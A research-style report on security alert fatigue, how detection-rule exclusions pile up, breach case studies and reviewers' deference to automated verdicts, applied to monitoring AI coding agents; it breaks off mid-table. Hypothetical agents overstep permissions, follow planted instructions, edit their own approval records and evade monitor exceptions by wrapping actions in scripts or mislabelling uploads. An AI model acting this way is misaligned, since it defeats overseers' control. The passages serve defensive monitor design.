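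One useful test is whether a detector that identified every event correctly, but had no information about the organisation, would still raise the alert. It would not raise the furniture alert, since a better rule could distinguish an order from a command. It would still raise the Java alert because the software really is vulnerable, and only someone who knows that the company has accepted the risk can dismiss it.

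Analysts gather that kind of knowledge while they validate an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues found a similar process in all seven SOCs. Analysts look first at the tools they trust, check whether other sources support the alert, and ask questions such as whether the activity is still going on and which processes were running on the server. The logs usually answer those questions, but the explanation for the alert is often somewhere else. One team investigated heavy traffic from a customer to another company before learning that the customer had recently bought that company. Another analyst had been misled by a customer's silence on a Friday, which was not a working day there. A third described a flood of unfamiliar diagnostic traffic from a newly installed security tool that nobody had told the analysts about, even though the network team sat beside them.

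Some analysts cannot get the context even when they know what to ask for. SOCs that work for outside customers see only what each customer chooses to share, and an analyst on a government contract may lack the clearance to view the network diagram. One engineer said that analysts in this position tend to pass doubtful alerts on to the customer to be safe, which leaves the customer with the same work.

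From these complaints, Alahmadi and colleagues derived five properties that an alert should have. A reliable alert comes from a specific rule that doesn't depend on details attackers change constantly, such as internet addresses, and its designers measure false alarms and benign triggers separately. An explainable alert gives the reason it fired, which many commercial tools hide or reduce to a sentence. Analytical means that the tool supports the analyst's own reasoning and questions. A contextual alert takes account of the network and the business, including working hours. A transferable detector can adapt to a new organisation, since the same traffic may be routine in one company and alarming in another. The researchers did not test whether alerts with these properties lead to better decisions. Three of the five clearly depend on knowledge of the particular organisation or the analyst's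 experience of it.

### Why practitioners disagree about false positives

Three years earlier, 15 of the 18 analysts and managers interviewed for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) had said almost the opposite, that false positives were not a major issue. (According to the paper's introduction, nobody thought they were, but its breakdown shows one analyst and two managers who did.) All the participants corrected false positives by hand as they met them. One manager offered to eliminate them all, which would have meant missing some real attacks.

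Alahmadi and colleagues started from this contradiction, and their distinction may resolve it. If practitioners use "false positive" only for a rule that misfires, they can truthfully say that false positives are under control, because they fix misfiring rules. The benign triggers are still in the queue, but people complain about them under other names, such as noise. The most common complaint that Kokulu and colleagues recorded, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was low visibility, meaning that the SOC did not know what devices were on the network or how they were connected. This fits the same reading, because an analyst who doesn't know what a machine is for will struggle to recognise its normal behaviour as harmless.

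The two studies' definitions of a false positive don't easily explain why their findings differ. Kokulu and colleagues define it as legitimate activity that a system classifies as malicious, which seems to include benign triggers. The Oxford survey asked about tools that detect a security event when there wasn't one, which is closer to the narrow sense, and most respondents still said this happened frequently. A simpler explanation may be that the Oxford survey asked how often false positives occur, while Kokulu and colleagues asked how much they matter. A team can face false positives every day and handle them well enough not to call them a major problem. Both samples were also small and recruited largely through the researchers' contacts, so the two groups may have worked in different kinds of SOC.

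NCSA's data support the Oxford account of what is in the alert queue, at least for one SOC, but they can't show what Kokulu's interviewees meant. *Ruling the Unruly*, a paper on writing less noisy detection rules, notes that researchers still disagree, with some seeing missed threats as the bigger problem for SOCs and others blaming imprecise rules. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) reports that false positives remain the leading operational burden.

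### How many alerts nobody investigates

Surveys of SOC workload are much larger than these interview studies but harder to interpret. Fuchs cites the 2025 SOC survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for the figure that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. The published report, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), does not contain that figure, which may come from answers that SANS did not publish. The next edition, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), covers 444 practitioners and does not give such a figure either, but it lists a lack of context and too many unconnected alerts among practitioners' complaints.

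Security vendors' published figures vary widely. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. A survey of 1,450 people, summarised in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026), found an average of 2,992 alerts a day, with 63% unaddressed. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026) puts the uninvestigated share at 28% on average, with a median of 22%. The same company's survey a year earlier had found nearly 40%, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Prophet Security Report Highlights Urgent Need for AI in SOCs*. All of these surveys come from companies that sell AI products to security teams, so they have an interest in large numbers.

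Part of the spread may come from how respondents interpret "investigated". NCSA's router handled 45% of alerts with no person involved, and some respondents might count such alerts as investigated while others would not. Answers also depend on the respondent's role. In Crowley's 2026 survey, 59% of security executives said that management pays close attention to the SOC's hiring needs, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. The two groups may also disagree about the backlog.

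A survey cannot show what the unread alerts were. Leaving half the queue unread would be sensible if that half consisted of logging failures and scheduled scans, but reckless if nobody knew what was in it. In Prophet Security's survey, which comes closest to addressing this, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved to matter, and 34% said this had happened at least three times in twelve months. These percentages are shares of organisations, not of alerts. An organisation that receives 960 alerts a day (the average in the company's 2025 survey) and leaves 28% of them alone ignores about 98,000 a year, so three bad misses would be about one in 33,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the three misses did and whether anyone could have picked them out.

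### When an agent's action is authorised

An AI monitor is likely to encounter benign triggers too. Suppose a coding agent deletes a table of old customer records. In one session, the company's retention policy requires the deletion and the database's owner has approved it. In another, the agent is trying to clear a disk-space error and picks the table because it is large. The command is the same both times, so a monitor that receives only commands must flag both or pass both, however capable its model is and wherever its threshold is set.

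This is one reason to show the monitor more than the agent's actions. The reviewers that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their coding agents read the user's messages, which would show that the user had asked for a deletion. Those messages might not show an approval in a ticketing system, a standing policy that nobody repeated in the chat, or a colleague's agreement in a meeting. Such context is missing in the same way as it was in the examples of the acquired company and the quiet Friday. An analyst can call the customer to find out, but a monitor needs access to a record or someone to ask.

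The worked case of a million agent actions a day suggests how much such knowledge could help. The monitor raised 16 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones. Nobody has published a comparable count of benign triggers for agents, so this illustration uses NCSA's share and treats half of the false alerts as benign triggers. A new detector that removed all the other false alerts would still leave 2,500, and only 0.6% of its alerts would be true. If the company also gave the monitor a record of approvals that explained nine in ten of the benign triggers, 250 false alerts would remain and 6% of all alerts would be true.

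At NCSA, a list of the outside testers' addresses was enough to explain 19% of all alerts. The researchers had to piece together much of this knowledge afterwards, and some of it had never been written down. A company that runs agents could record each approval when someone gives it, along with the action it covers and when it expires. The agent must not be able to edit that record, because it could then approve its own actions, whether by itself or by following instructions someone had planted. A broad approval would also work much like an exclusion and could hide something harmful in the same way.

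Failed attacks also have a counterpart in AI monitoring, when an agent reads a web page containing planted instructions and ignores them. A monitor that raises an alert has correctly detected the instructions but wrongly implicated the agent, an error like that of the Gemma monitor that rated whole conversations. Security staff may still want to know that someone is planting instructions, but they could get that from a daily count, which would keep those alerts out of the queue for agents that have misbehaved.

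Malware on a server is a problem whoever put it there, but much of what developers fear from an overeager agent is harmful only because nobody permitted it. To judge such an action, the monitor has to work out what the user allowed, and users are often vague. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up the project" may not have decided whether that includes the old test data, in which case even a better monitor couldn't infer the answer. The monitor can at least ask the user before the action happens, which NCSA's researchers could not do with their 3.4 million unexplained alerts. But each question is another approval request, and too many of those lead users to grant blanket permissions, as happened at OpenAI.

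## How noisy alerts are silenced and real ones dismissed

When harmless activity keeps setting off a detection rule, somebody usually edits the rule until the false alerts stop. Analysts then triage the remaining alerts and sometimes dismiss a real one. Either the edit or the dismissal can cause a security team to miss an attack. Edits to public rules leave a dated revision history, but investigators usually discover a wrong dismissal only when they reconstruct the breach that followed.

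### How an exclusion gets into a rule

Sigma is a format for detection rules that teams can translate for many SIEM systems, and SigmaHQ is a public repository of Sigma rules written by practitioners from many organisations. One of its rules raises an alert when someone deletes or disables certain scheduled tasks that protect Windows, including those of Microsoft's Defender antivirus. An intruder might well do that, but every Defender upgrade also triggered the rule, because upgrades remove the tasks and add them back. In December 2022 a maintainer stopped the upgrade alerts by excluding account names ending in a dollar sign, which belong to machines rather than people.

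*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) explains why the alternatives to an exclusion are usually worse. Maintainers rarely have the authority to remove the software that causes the noise. Rewriting the rule more precisely takes time and testing, and is often impossible because nothing in the log record separates the harmless case from the harmful one. Lowering the severity score leaves just as many alerts, and deleting the rule gives up the detection. An exclusion takes little effort, is specific, and leaves the rest of the rule working.

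An exclusion is also permanent unless somebody revisits it. People have a reason to add one when alerts are noisy, but nobody is responsible for removing it later. The Defender rule includes a comment explaining the exclusion but no date or condition for reconsidering it. To remove it safely, a maintainer would have to check whether upgrades still cause the problem and whether anything now depends on the exclusion.

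### Nine years of rule changes

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U examined whether exclusions accumulate by analysing 8,234 revisions to the logic of 2,355 SigmaHQ rules, covering just over nine years up to April 2026. They could work from the text alone because a Sigma rule is applied to each log record separately, so its wording fully determines which records it ignores.

The program compares each version of a rule with the next. It counts the conditions that select events, the conditions that exclude them, and the values listed in the excluding conditions. It records an added exclusion when the number of excluding conditions increases, or when that number stays the same but the conditions list more values. It does not record one if the number of selecting conditions also increased, because a maintainer who extends a rule to new events may add an exclusion just to make the extension usable, and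 the rule then covers more than it did before.

Counting the values matters because many exclusions leave a rule's structure unchanged. For example, one rule watches for access to the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, and already had a list of programs to ignore. In November 2021 a maintainer added one program to the list and changed nothing else in the file. Of the 1,642 added exclusions in the study, 503 took this form.

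Maintainers withdrew exclusions only 304 times, or once for every 5.4 additions. Most rules never gained an exclusion, but of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more and 37 with fewer. The net number of exclusions per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, so the growth of the repository does not explain the increase.

An earlier study of the same repository, by Long and Evans, found that when maintainers reversed a change, they typically did so within about five days. That figure leaves out changes that nobody reversed. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U instead followed each exclusion from the day it appeared, using the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They estimate that 96.6% of exclusions last at least a month, 89.9% at least a year and 86.7% at least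 three years. Three quarters of the removals came within the first year.

Some of those removals only changed how an exclusion was written. One rule alerts when a program loads a Windows library for managing backup copies of a disk. Backup software does this routinely, and ransomware does it just before encrypting a victim's files for extortion. The rule gained 27 exclusions over the years, and 24 were still in force at the end. Maintainers had replaced the other three with equivalent versions written differently. In October 2022 the rule also began to ignore every program in the Program Files folder, where most Windows software lives. According to a comment, users should replace the folder with the specific applications they run, but the exclusion was still there three and a half years later, and everyone who copies the rule copies the exclusion too.

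### Whether long-lived exclusions are a problem

An exclusion for software that still behaves the same way ought to stay, so the 86.7% figure alone is not evidence of neglect. A better test is whether maintainers pay more attention to the exclusions that could do the most harm. Each Sigma rule is labelled with the attack techniques it is meant to detect, and 71 of the exclusions were on rules that were the repository's only rule for some technique. Maintainers who weighed the consequences might revisit these sooner. But 63 of the 71 were still in force, compared with 1,093 of the 1,268 on rules whose techniques were also covered by other rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

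The smaller group had only eight removals, so this is weak evidence that the two groups are the same. The true removal rate could easily be 50% higher for the riskier exclusions than for the others, though it is probably not twice as high. The labels are also unreliable, because rule writers choose them and nobody checks them. Still, there is no sign of the extra care one would hope for with riskier exclusions.

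Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U suggest an explanation that they did not test. People usually reconsider a rule because it has raised an alert. An exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt someone to reconsider it, while the rule still fires on other events and so appears to be working. This would explain why most removals happen while somebody still remembers the change.

To validate the program, one author labelled 120 revisions by hand without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 detected exclusions that the author could judge, 48 were genuine, a precision of 0.828 (95% interval 0.711 to 0.904). The estimated recall was 0.911, but this relies on very few cases, because the author judged only 13 of the 5,861 revisions in the largest group, where the program detected no change to the exclusions. There was no second labeller, and 27 of the 120 revisions could not be decided from the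 text.

The main finding probably holds despite these problems. Scaling the additions down to match the measured precision, while counting every withdrawal as real, still gives 4.5 additions per withdrawal. The counting program's known errors also tend to make the ratio too low. For example, when a maintainer replaces two named programs in a rule with a whole folder, the counting program records a withdrawal even though the rule now ignores more.

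A larger limitation is that SigmaHQ is not a working SOC. Its maintainers respond to complaints from many organisations and have no network of their own to watch. A company's engineers know which software they run, so they might clean up their rules more often, or they might do it less because nobody outside can see those rules. The study does show that organisations using SigmaHQ's rules inherit a growing set of exclusions, many for software they may never have installed, but it can't show that any exclusion ever hid an attack.

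### Ranking alerts instead of suppressing them

An exclusion silences an alert even on a day when the same machine is setting off five others. Risk-based alerting, which security teams have used since about 2018, keeps the alert and scores it according to what else is happening. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic may each be too common to investigate, but all three on one computer in one day could mean malware is stealing data. Some teams report large improvements, but these results come only from their own deployments.

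Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, ran the first systematic test. They formalised five assumptions about when an alert is more likely to be real: when it has a high severity level, arrives in a burst, comes with many different kinds of alert on the same machine, is rare, or does not recur on a regular schedule. They scored each alert from 0 to 1 on each assumption and combined the scores in a weighted average. They tested this on eight sets of labelled alerts, using weights tuned on the other seven sets each time so that no set was scored with weights tuned on its own labels.

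The combined score reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity. Variety was the most useful signal, scoring 0.87 alone, while rarity and irregular timing each did no better than chance. In one set, only 44 of 9,186 alerts were real. Analysts who read the top tenth of the ranking would have found 43 of them, compared with about 29 if they had sorted by severity. They would still have read more than 900 alerts, over 95% of them false, but they could have skipped the rest and missed only one real alert.

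These conditions were easier than a real SOC's. Only one of the eight sets contained genuine company activity, and even there the researchers staged the attack. Real alerts made up between 0.5% and 98% of each set, compared with 0.01% at the Illinois supercomputing centre. Uetz and colleagues did not test whether analysts would trust the ranking enough to skip the lowest-ranked alerts.

The best version of the score uses alerts from both before and after an event, which means waiting about half an hour. With earlier alerts only, the average AUC fell to 0.75, barely better than sorting by severity. An AI monitor that must allow or block an action immediately has only those earlier alerts. The full method would suit monitors that review an agent's session after it has ended, where a suspicious but common action could count for more if the agent had done several other odd things that day.

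### Target, 2013

Even an alert that reaches the right people may not lead to action. In late 2013 attackers stole the details of 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. The fullest official account, the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), relies on press reports and outside technical analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation.

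The attackers entered the network on 12 November. Around 28 November Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server, and on 30 November the attackers installed a program to send out the stolen card data. FireEye, a malware detection system that Target had bought earlier that year, raised an urgent alert. It raised more when the attackers updated their program on 2 and 3 December. Data began to leave the network on 2 December, so acting on the first FireEye alert within about two days could have prevented the theft. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

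Alahmadi and colleagues report that analysts in Bangalore picked up the alarm and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The reason is less certain, but the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff thought the team could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. Target's finance chief told the committee that the company was asking whether different judgements might have led to different outcomes, according to Advisen's *Target missed chances to prevent massive data breach* (2014).

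FireEye could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Experts quoted in *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function was known to mistake legitimate data for malware and could halt a business's email and web traffic. False alerts may therefore have hurt Target by making automatic deletion too disruptive to use and by making the warnings easy to doubt.

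### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services, had much longer to react. After a ransomware attack, its board commissioned an independent review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), which drew on internal emails and interviews. On 18 March 2021, a staff member opened a malicious spreadsheet. On 31 March, antivirus software on the same computer detected Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz, two tools that ransomware groups commonly use. The software was in monitor mode, so it recorded the threat without blocking it, and the HSE did not investigate.

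The attacker did little more until 7 May, then began taking over servers. On 12 May the HSE's security provider escalated alerts on two of them and asked for full scans, which the HSE ran. The next day the provider wrote that there had been unhandled threats on at least 16 systems since 7 May. The HSE's security team responded by asking colleagues to restart the servers.

Meanwhile a hospital had asked the HSE about suspicious activity involving two internet addresses, which turned out to belong to HSE servers. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022) identifies the hospital as Beaumont Hospital. The HSE investigated and wrongly concluded that the activity had started at the hospital. The attacker launched the ransomware at about one in the morning on 14 May. The HSE shut down all its IT systems, and many staff went back to pen and paper. Recovery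 took more than four months, even though the attacker released a decryption key within a week.

HSE staff treated each of these alerts as a fault on a particular machine and responded with a scan or a restart, which did nothing about the intruder. Nobody there appears to have called the alerts false. On 10 May, another hospital asked its security provider whether to worry about Cobalt Strike alerts. The provider said the risk was low because the antivirus software had dealt with the threat. According to PwC, the software had failed to quarantine the files, and the hospital was among those where the ransomware ran four days later.

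The number of alerts may not have been the main reason the HSE mishandled them. It had about 15 cybersecurity staff for more than 70,000 devices, and PwC found that they lacked the expertise for their jobs. The Irish Times' *Timeline to a cyberattack* quotes the review's similar finding that staff did not act properly on Cobalt Strike detections on six servers on 7 May.

Two other organisations targeted by the same attacker acted on their alerts. Beaumont brought in investigators, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. It does not appear on PwC's list of places where the ransomware ran. The Department of Health received a warning from its security provider on 13 May, called in the national cybersecurity agency and installed new monitoring software on most of its systems. This stopped the ransomware on the vast majority of them.

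### 3CX, 2023

3CX makes internet phone software and has more than 600,000 customers. In March 2023 it unknowingly distributed versions of its desktop app that contained malicious code. Antivirus products were detecting the campaign as early as 22 March, according to NCSC Ireland's *3CX Supply Chain Compromise*. That day a customer asked on the company's forum whether anyone else was getting alerts like those from SentinelOne, a security product (Goodin, 2023, *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious*). Forum moderators appeared to blame a SentinelOne error and sent customers to SentinelOne for help, TechTarget reported. When one customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne, a representative replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call them all, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*.

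In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, chief executive Nick Galea explained that the company did not take the alert very seriously because security products often flagged internet phone apps. 3CX did upload the app to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. It repeated the check a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023). 3CX began a full investigation only after the security firm CrowdStrike reported on 29 March that the app was part of an attack.

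Galea's reasoning was sensible but incomplete. Earlier flags had presumably been false, and the company looked for a second opinion. But SentinelOne had reacted to suspicious activity by the app, whereas a clean scan shows only that other products did not recognise the file as malicious. 3CX also had evidence from several customers, who were reporting the same alert about the app at the same time. The quickest way to resolve the disagreement would have been to ask SentinelOne what it had detected.

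SentinelOne had been blocking the infected app for about a week, so customers who left it alone were better off. Anyone who believed the forum posts and wrote an exclusion for the app would have let the malware run. 3CX now has a forum section, *Security / Anti Virus Alerts*, where staff promise to pass each alert on to the company whose product raised it.

### What breach reports leave out

Breach reports cover only the dismissals that ended badly, so they can show how people come to ignore a correct alert but not how often it happens. Suppose two companies each dismiss 100,000 alerts a year. One is wrong ten times and the other once, and one wrong dismissal in ten leads to a breach large enough for a public report. The first company would have a report about once a year and the second about once a decade, but the reports would read much the same, because each would describe an analyst seeing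 a correct alert and closing it.

Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators already know which alert mattered. Whether Target's team was careless depends on how many other urgent alerts it was receiving, which the Senate staff did not know. At another retailer, Neiman Marcus, intruders set off nearly 60,000 alarms that staff took for false positives, according to *Target ignored its own warning system*. That number would be less damning if harmless activity had set off millions more. The HSE's failure is easier to judge because PwC describes what two other organisations did about the same attacker in the same week, though that comparison exists only because the attack succeeded elsewhere.

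The exclusion study has the opposite weakness, because it follows every exclusion, good or bad, but has no record of the attacks those exclusions may have hidden. Combining the two kinds of evidence doesn't give a failure rate for SOCs. To measure its own rate, a team can stage attacks on its network, as Uetz and colleagues did at one company, and count how many of the resulting alerts its analysts dismiss.

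### How exceptions could build up in AI monitors

A developer whose monitor interrupts agents too often can raise the threshold for an alert, add commands to an allow-list (a list of actions the monitor lets through), or write an instruction into the monitor's prompt. OpenAI and other developers already tune their monitors, and each change may be as reasonable as an exclusion in a Sigma rule. Exceptions are likely to accumulate in monitors too, because needless interruptions annoy people immediately and unnecessary exceptions don't. This is an inference, since there does not yet seem to be a public revision history of a monitor's prompt to compare with SigmaHQ's.

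Suppose a monitor keeps flagging AI agents' uploads to a company's test server, and an engineer adds a line to the monitor's prompt saying that these uploads are routine. Six months later, the agents start handling customer records, and one uploads a batch of them to the test server, which outside contractors can read. Because of the added line, the monitor raises no alert, so nobody has a reason to look at the line again.

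Prompt instructions are less predictable than exclusions. The text of a Sigma rule determines exactly what it ignores, but a language model has to interpret an instruction and may extend the exception to other servers or other kinds of data. A new version of the model might also interpret the same instruction differently. Raising a threshold is even less selective. If harmless package installations often score 7 out of 10, a developer who raises the threshold to 8 also misses every leaked password that scores 7.

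The remedies that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U propose would carry over fairly easily to AI monitoring. The two suggest giving each exclusion an expiry or review date, so that someone has to decide whether to keep it. But with 200 exclusions and a 90-day limit, a reviewer would have to check more than two a day, and might soon start renewing them unread. It therefore makes sense to start with the exclusions that could do the most harm.

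For file paths in the Sigma rules, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U rank exclusions by how much they cover and whether an intruder could satisfy them without special privileges. About 12% were both broad and easy to satisfy, which gives 657 entries to check first out of 5,336. Another 18% were narrow and protected, and could be left alone. An AI developer could ask similar questions about the agent, as in these invented examples:

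| Exception | How much it covers | Can the agent create the circumstance? | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass any command that begins with "python" | Almost anything | Yes, by putting the action in a script | At once |
| Pass uploads described as test data | Any data | Yes, by describing them that way | At once |
| Pass deletions in the temporary folder | One folder | Yes, by moving files there first | Soon |
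| Pass one deployment command from an account the agent cannot use | One command | No | At the normal expiry date |

The ranking should also reflect how bad the excluded action could be and whether another check would catch it. An exception that lets an agent read a public web page can wait, even if it is broad.

Developers can also preserve the evidence that an exception normally removes. The monitor could keep recording what it would have flagged without the exception, and a reviewer could sample those records when the exception is due to expire. Before a new exception takes effect, the developer could apply it to the monitor and rerun stored transcripts of known harmful actions to see whether they are still caught. A SOC can do something similar with old logs, but AI developers have an advantage because a transcript contains most of the monitor's original input.

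The HSE case also suggests investigating alerts that a monitor appears to have handled. If a monitor blocks an agent from sending a password to an outside address, the attempt still needs an explanation, even though nothing leaked. The agent may have been following planted instructions, and those may still be in a file that other agents will read.

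## Experiments on people who review automated verdicts

Unlike breach reports, experiments can show how often people dismiss a correct alert, because the researchers know the right answer in every case. Researchers can also plant errors in the automated verdicts to see who catches them. But participants typically work for an hour or so on simplified cases, and their mistakes have little consequence for them.

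### Sorting alerts when most are false

Security teams have long complained that false alarms make analysts worse at their jobs. Roden and Layman (2020) tested this in *Cry Wolf* with a web application that imitates an alert queue. Its alerts concern "impossible travel", where one account logs in from two cities too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in time. Some alerts are signs of a stolen password, while others come from VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another country, or from phones that connect through their home network while abroad. Most of the false alarms are therefore benign triggers, and a written playbook explains how to recognise them.

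*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports on 51 people, recruited at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, who each sorted 50 of these alerts. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 43 of the 50 (86%) were false for the other. The researchers didn't tell participants how reliable the alerts were or whether their answers were right.

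| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 26 |
| Share of true alarms escalated | median 83%, mean 78% | median 86%, mean 69% |
| Share of escalations that were correct (precision) | median 80%, mean 80% | median 33%, mean 42% |
| Time for the whole task | median 13.4 minutes | median 18.8 minutes |
| Share of all alerts judged correctly | mean 75% | mean 76% |

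The base rate is enough to explain the fall in precision. The paper treats the fall as a decline in performance and suggests that a detector with only 50% false alarms would make analysts more accurate, but both groups judged about three quarters of their alerts correctly. The first group's averages imply that its members wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alarms. Someone with the same error rates, given 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, would escalate about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones, for a precision of 31%, which is close to the second group's median.

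The evidence on missed attacks is weaker. Mean detection was nine points lower in the second group, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.098). With seven true alarms per person in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline of that size. The slowdown is clearer, at 21.4 seconds per alert compared with 15.6. People may grow more careful when they distrust a detector, or false alarms may just take longer to judge because someone has to find the innocent explanation. The paper leaves that comparison for later work.

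Cry Wolf gives little reason to think that a high share of false alarms worsens people's judgment within an hour, but it can't show how months of false alarms affect an analyst.

### Why people miss rare attacks

Cry Wolf's second group still saw one real attack in every seven alerts. When attacks are much rarer than that, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. The base-rate arithmetic doesn't account for this effect, because it assumes that the detection rate stays the same however rare attacks are.

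Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect in *Hacking The Human* with a simulated clerical job. Participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate. The study was small, with 33 students according to the security company Kaspersky. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1% group had 11 people who saw about 33 attacks in total. Kaspersky adds, though, that psychologists generally consider the effect proven.

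Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a prevalence paradox. As automation blocks more attacks, the ones that remain become rarer, and people become more likely to miss them. An attacker could also create this state deliberately. In the earlier example of a million agent actions a day, one alert in 313 was real, about a third of the lowest rate in this experiment.

When a triage system removes harmless alerts, real attacks make up more of the queue that people read. But the alerts it sets aside contain very few attacks. Anyone who checks those is more likely to miss an attack, both because an automated verdict has already labeled the alerts harmless and because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

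### Microsoft's trial of a phishing triage agent

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. The practitioners described a shift in concern from false positives to the attacks they might miss by relying too much on language models. The best evidence on whether this concern is justified comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft, described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

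The agent in the trial judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious, giving each a verdict of malicious or not malicious and a short written justification. Microsoft recruited outside security analysts to sort 25 such emails each, and 167 analysts remained after Bono excluded 13 who scored under 40%. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. Another 56, the "Aware" group, saw the agent's verdicts and justifications, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. The remaining 59, the "Blind" group, also had the flagged emails first, but saw no verdicts and didn't know that an agent had arranged the queue.

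The emails came from a set of 93 real reports, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent its mistakes. To make a false negative, Bono took a malicious email, changed the verdict to benign, and attached the justification from a similar harmless email. For example, Bono paired an email impersonating Microsoft 365 with the agent's justification for a real Microsoft 365 message. Every queue contained one false negative and one false positive, along with four malicious and 19 harmless emails that were correctly judged. The Aware group was told in its instructions that 80% of malicious verdicts and 95% of benign verdicts were correct.

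Here are the error rates of the Aware and control groups:

| Email | Agent's verdict | Analyst's error | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious (right) | Passes it | 12% | 18% |
| Malicious | Benign (wrong) | Passes it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless | Benign (right) | Flags it | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (wrong) | Flags it | 54% | 48% |

Analysts who saw a wrong benign verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who had no verdict (p = 0.001). Wrong malicious verdicts seemed to make little difference (54% compared with 48%, p = 0.568). The Aware group spent 53% more time than the control group on malicious emails. Bono concludes that analysts deferred to the benign verdicts but did not accept the malicious ones without scrutiny.

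Deference also reduced false flags. Analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent would have cleared when they worked without it, and 14% when they worked with it. Each queue had 19 such emails, so deference prevented about four false flags per queue and added 0.29 misses. With this mix of emails, deference does more harm than good only if a miss is more than about 14 times as bad as a false flag. Many security misses are that bad, but some missed phishing emails are not.

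The contrast between the two kinds of verdict is less certain than it looks in the table. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, the true effect of a wrong malicious verdict could be anywhere from 13 points fewer errors to 25 points more. The data show deference to benign verdicts but don't rule out a fair amount of deference to malicious ones.

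If the difference is real, the scoring doesn't seem to explain it. Analysts earned four points for catching a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless email. One in five malicious verdicts was wrong, and correcting one gained a point. One in twenty benign verdicts was wrong, and correcting one gained four points, so careful checking was worth 0.2 points per email in both cases. A more plausible explanation is that a malicious verdict gives the analyst something to check, such as a suspicious link, whereas a benign verdict means only that the agent found nothing.

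The order of the queue may also explain some of the 29-point gap, through the prevalence effect or tiredness. The Aware group judged the five flagged emails first, then 20 emails of which only one was malicious. In the control group's queue, one in five emails was malicious, and these were scattered throughout. The Blind group saw the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono breaks down errors by verdict only for the other two groups.

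### Whether people need to review benign verdicts

Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent judges benign, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this policy, because reviewing those emails takes time and analysts would catch little, since they mostly agree with the agent. Bono estimates that with a perfect agent, analysts who read only flagged emails find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If the agent's precision and recall are both 80% and a fifth of the emails are malicious, the figure is 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the emails the agent judges benign.

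Bono also says that these gains do not reduce protection. With a perfect agent, reviewers' recall rises from 79% to 88%. But when the agent's recall is 80%, reviewers' average recall in the trial falls to 70%. Bono reports no significant difference in this case, since the estimated effect was only four points after adjusting for experience (p = 0.497). However, a trial of this size could miss a drop in recall large enough to matter.

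The trial's figures can be used to estimate how many more malicious emails analysts would catch by also reviewing the agent's benign verdicts, though Bono's paper does not include this calculation. Suppose the agent flags 80% of the malicious emails. Analysts confirm 88% of those, so reviewing only the flagged mail catches 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of all malicious emails. If analysts also read the rest with the agent's verdicts, they catch 54% of the malicious emails the agent missed, which brings the total to 81%. If they read the rest as the control group did, without deferring to the agent, they catch 83% of the missed emails, for a total of 87%.

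This table applies the same rates to 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious (close to the share in Microsoft's sample), and assumes that 80% of the agent's flags are correct:

| What people review | Malicious emails caught | Recall | Harmless emails flagged | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only flagged emails | 84 | 70% | 13 | 5 hours |
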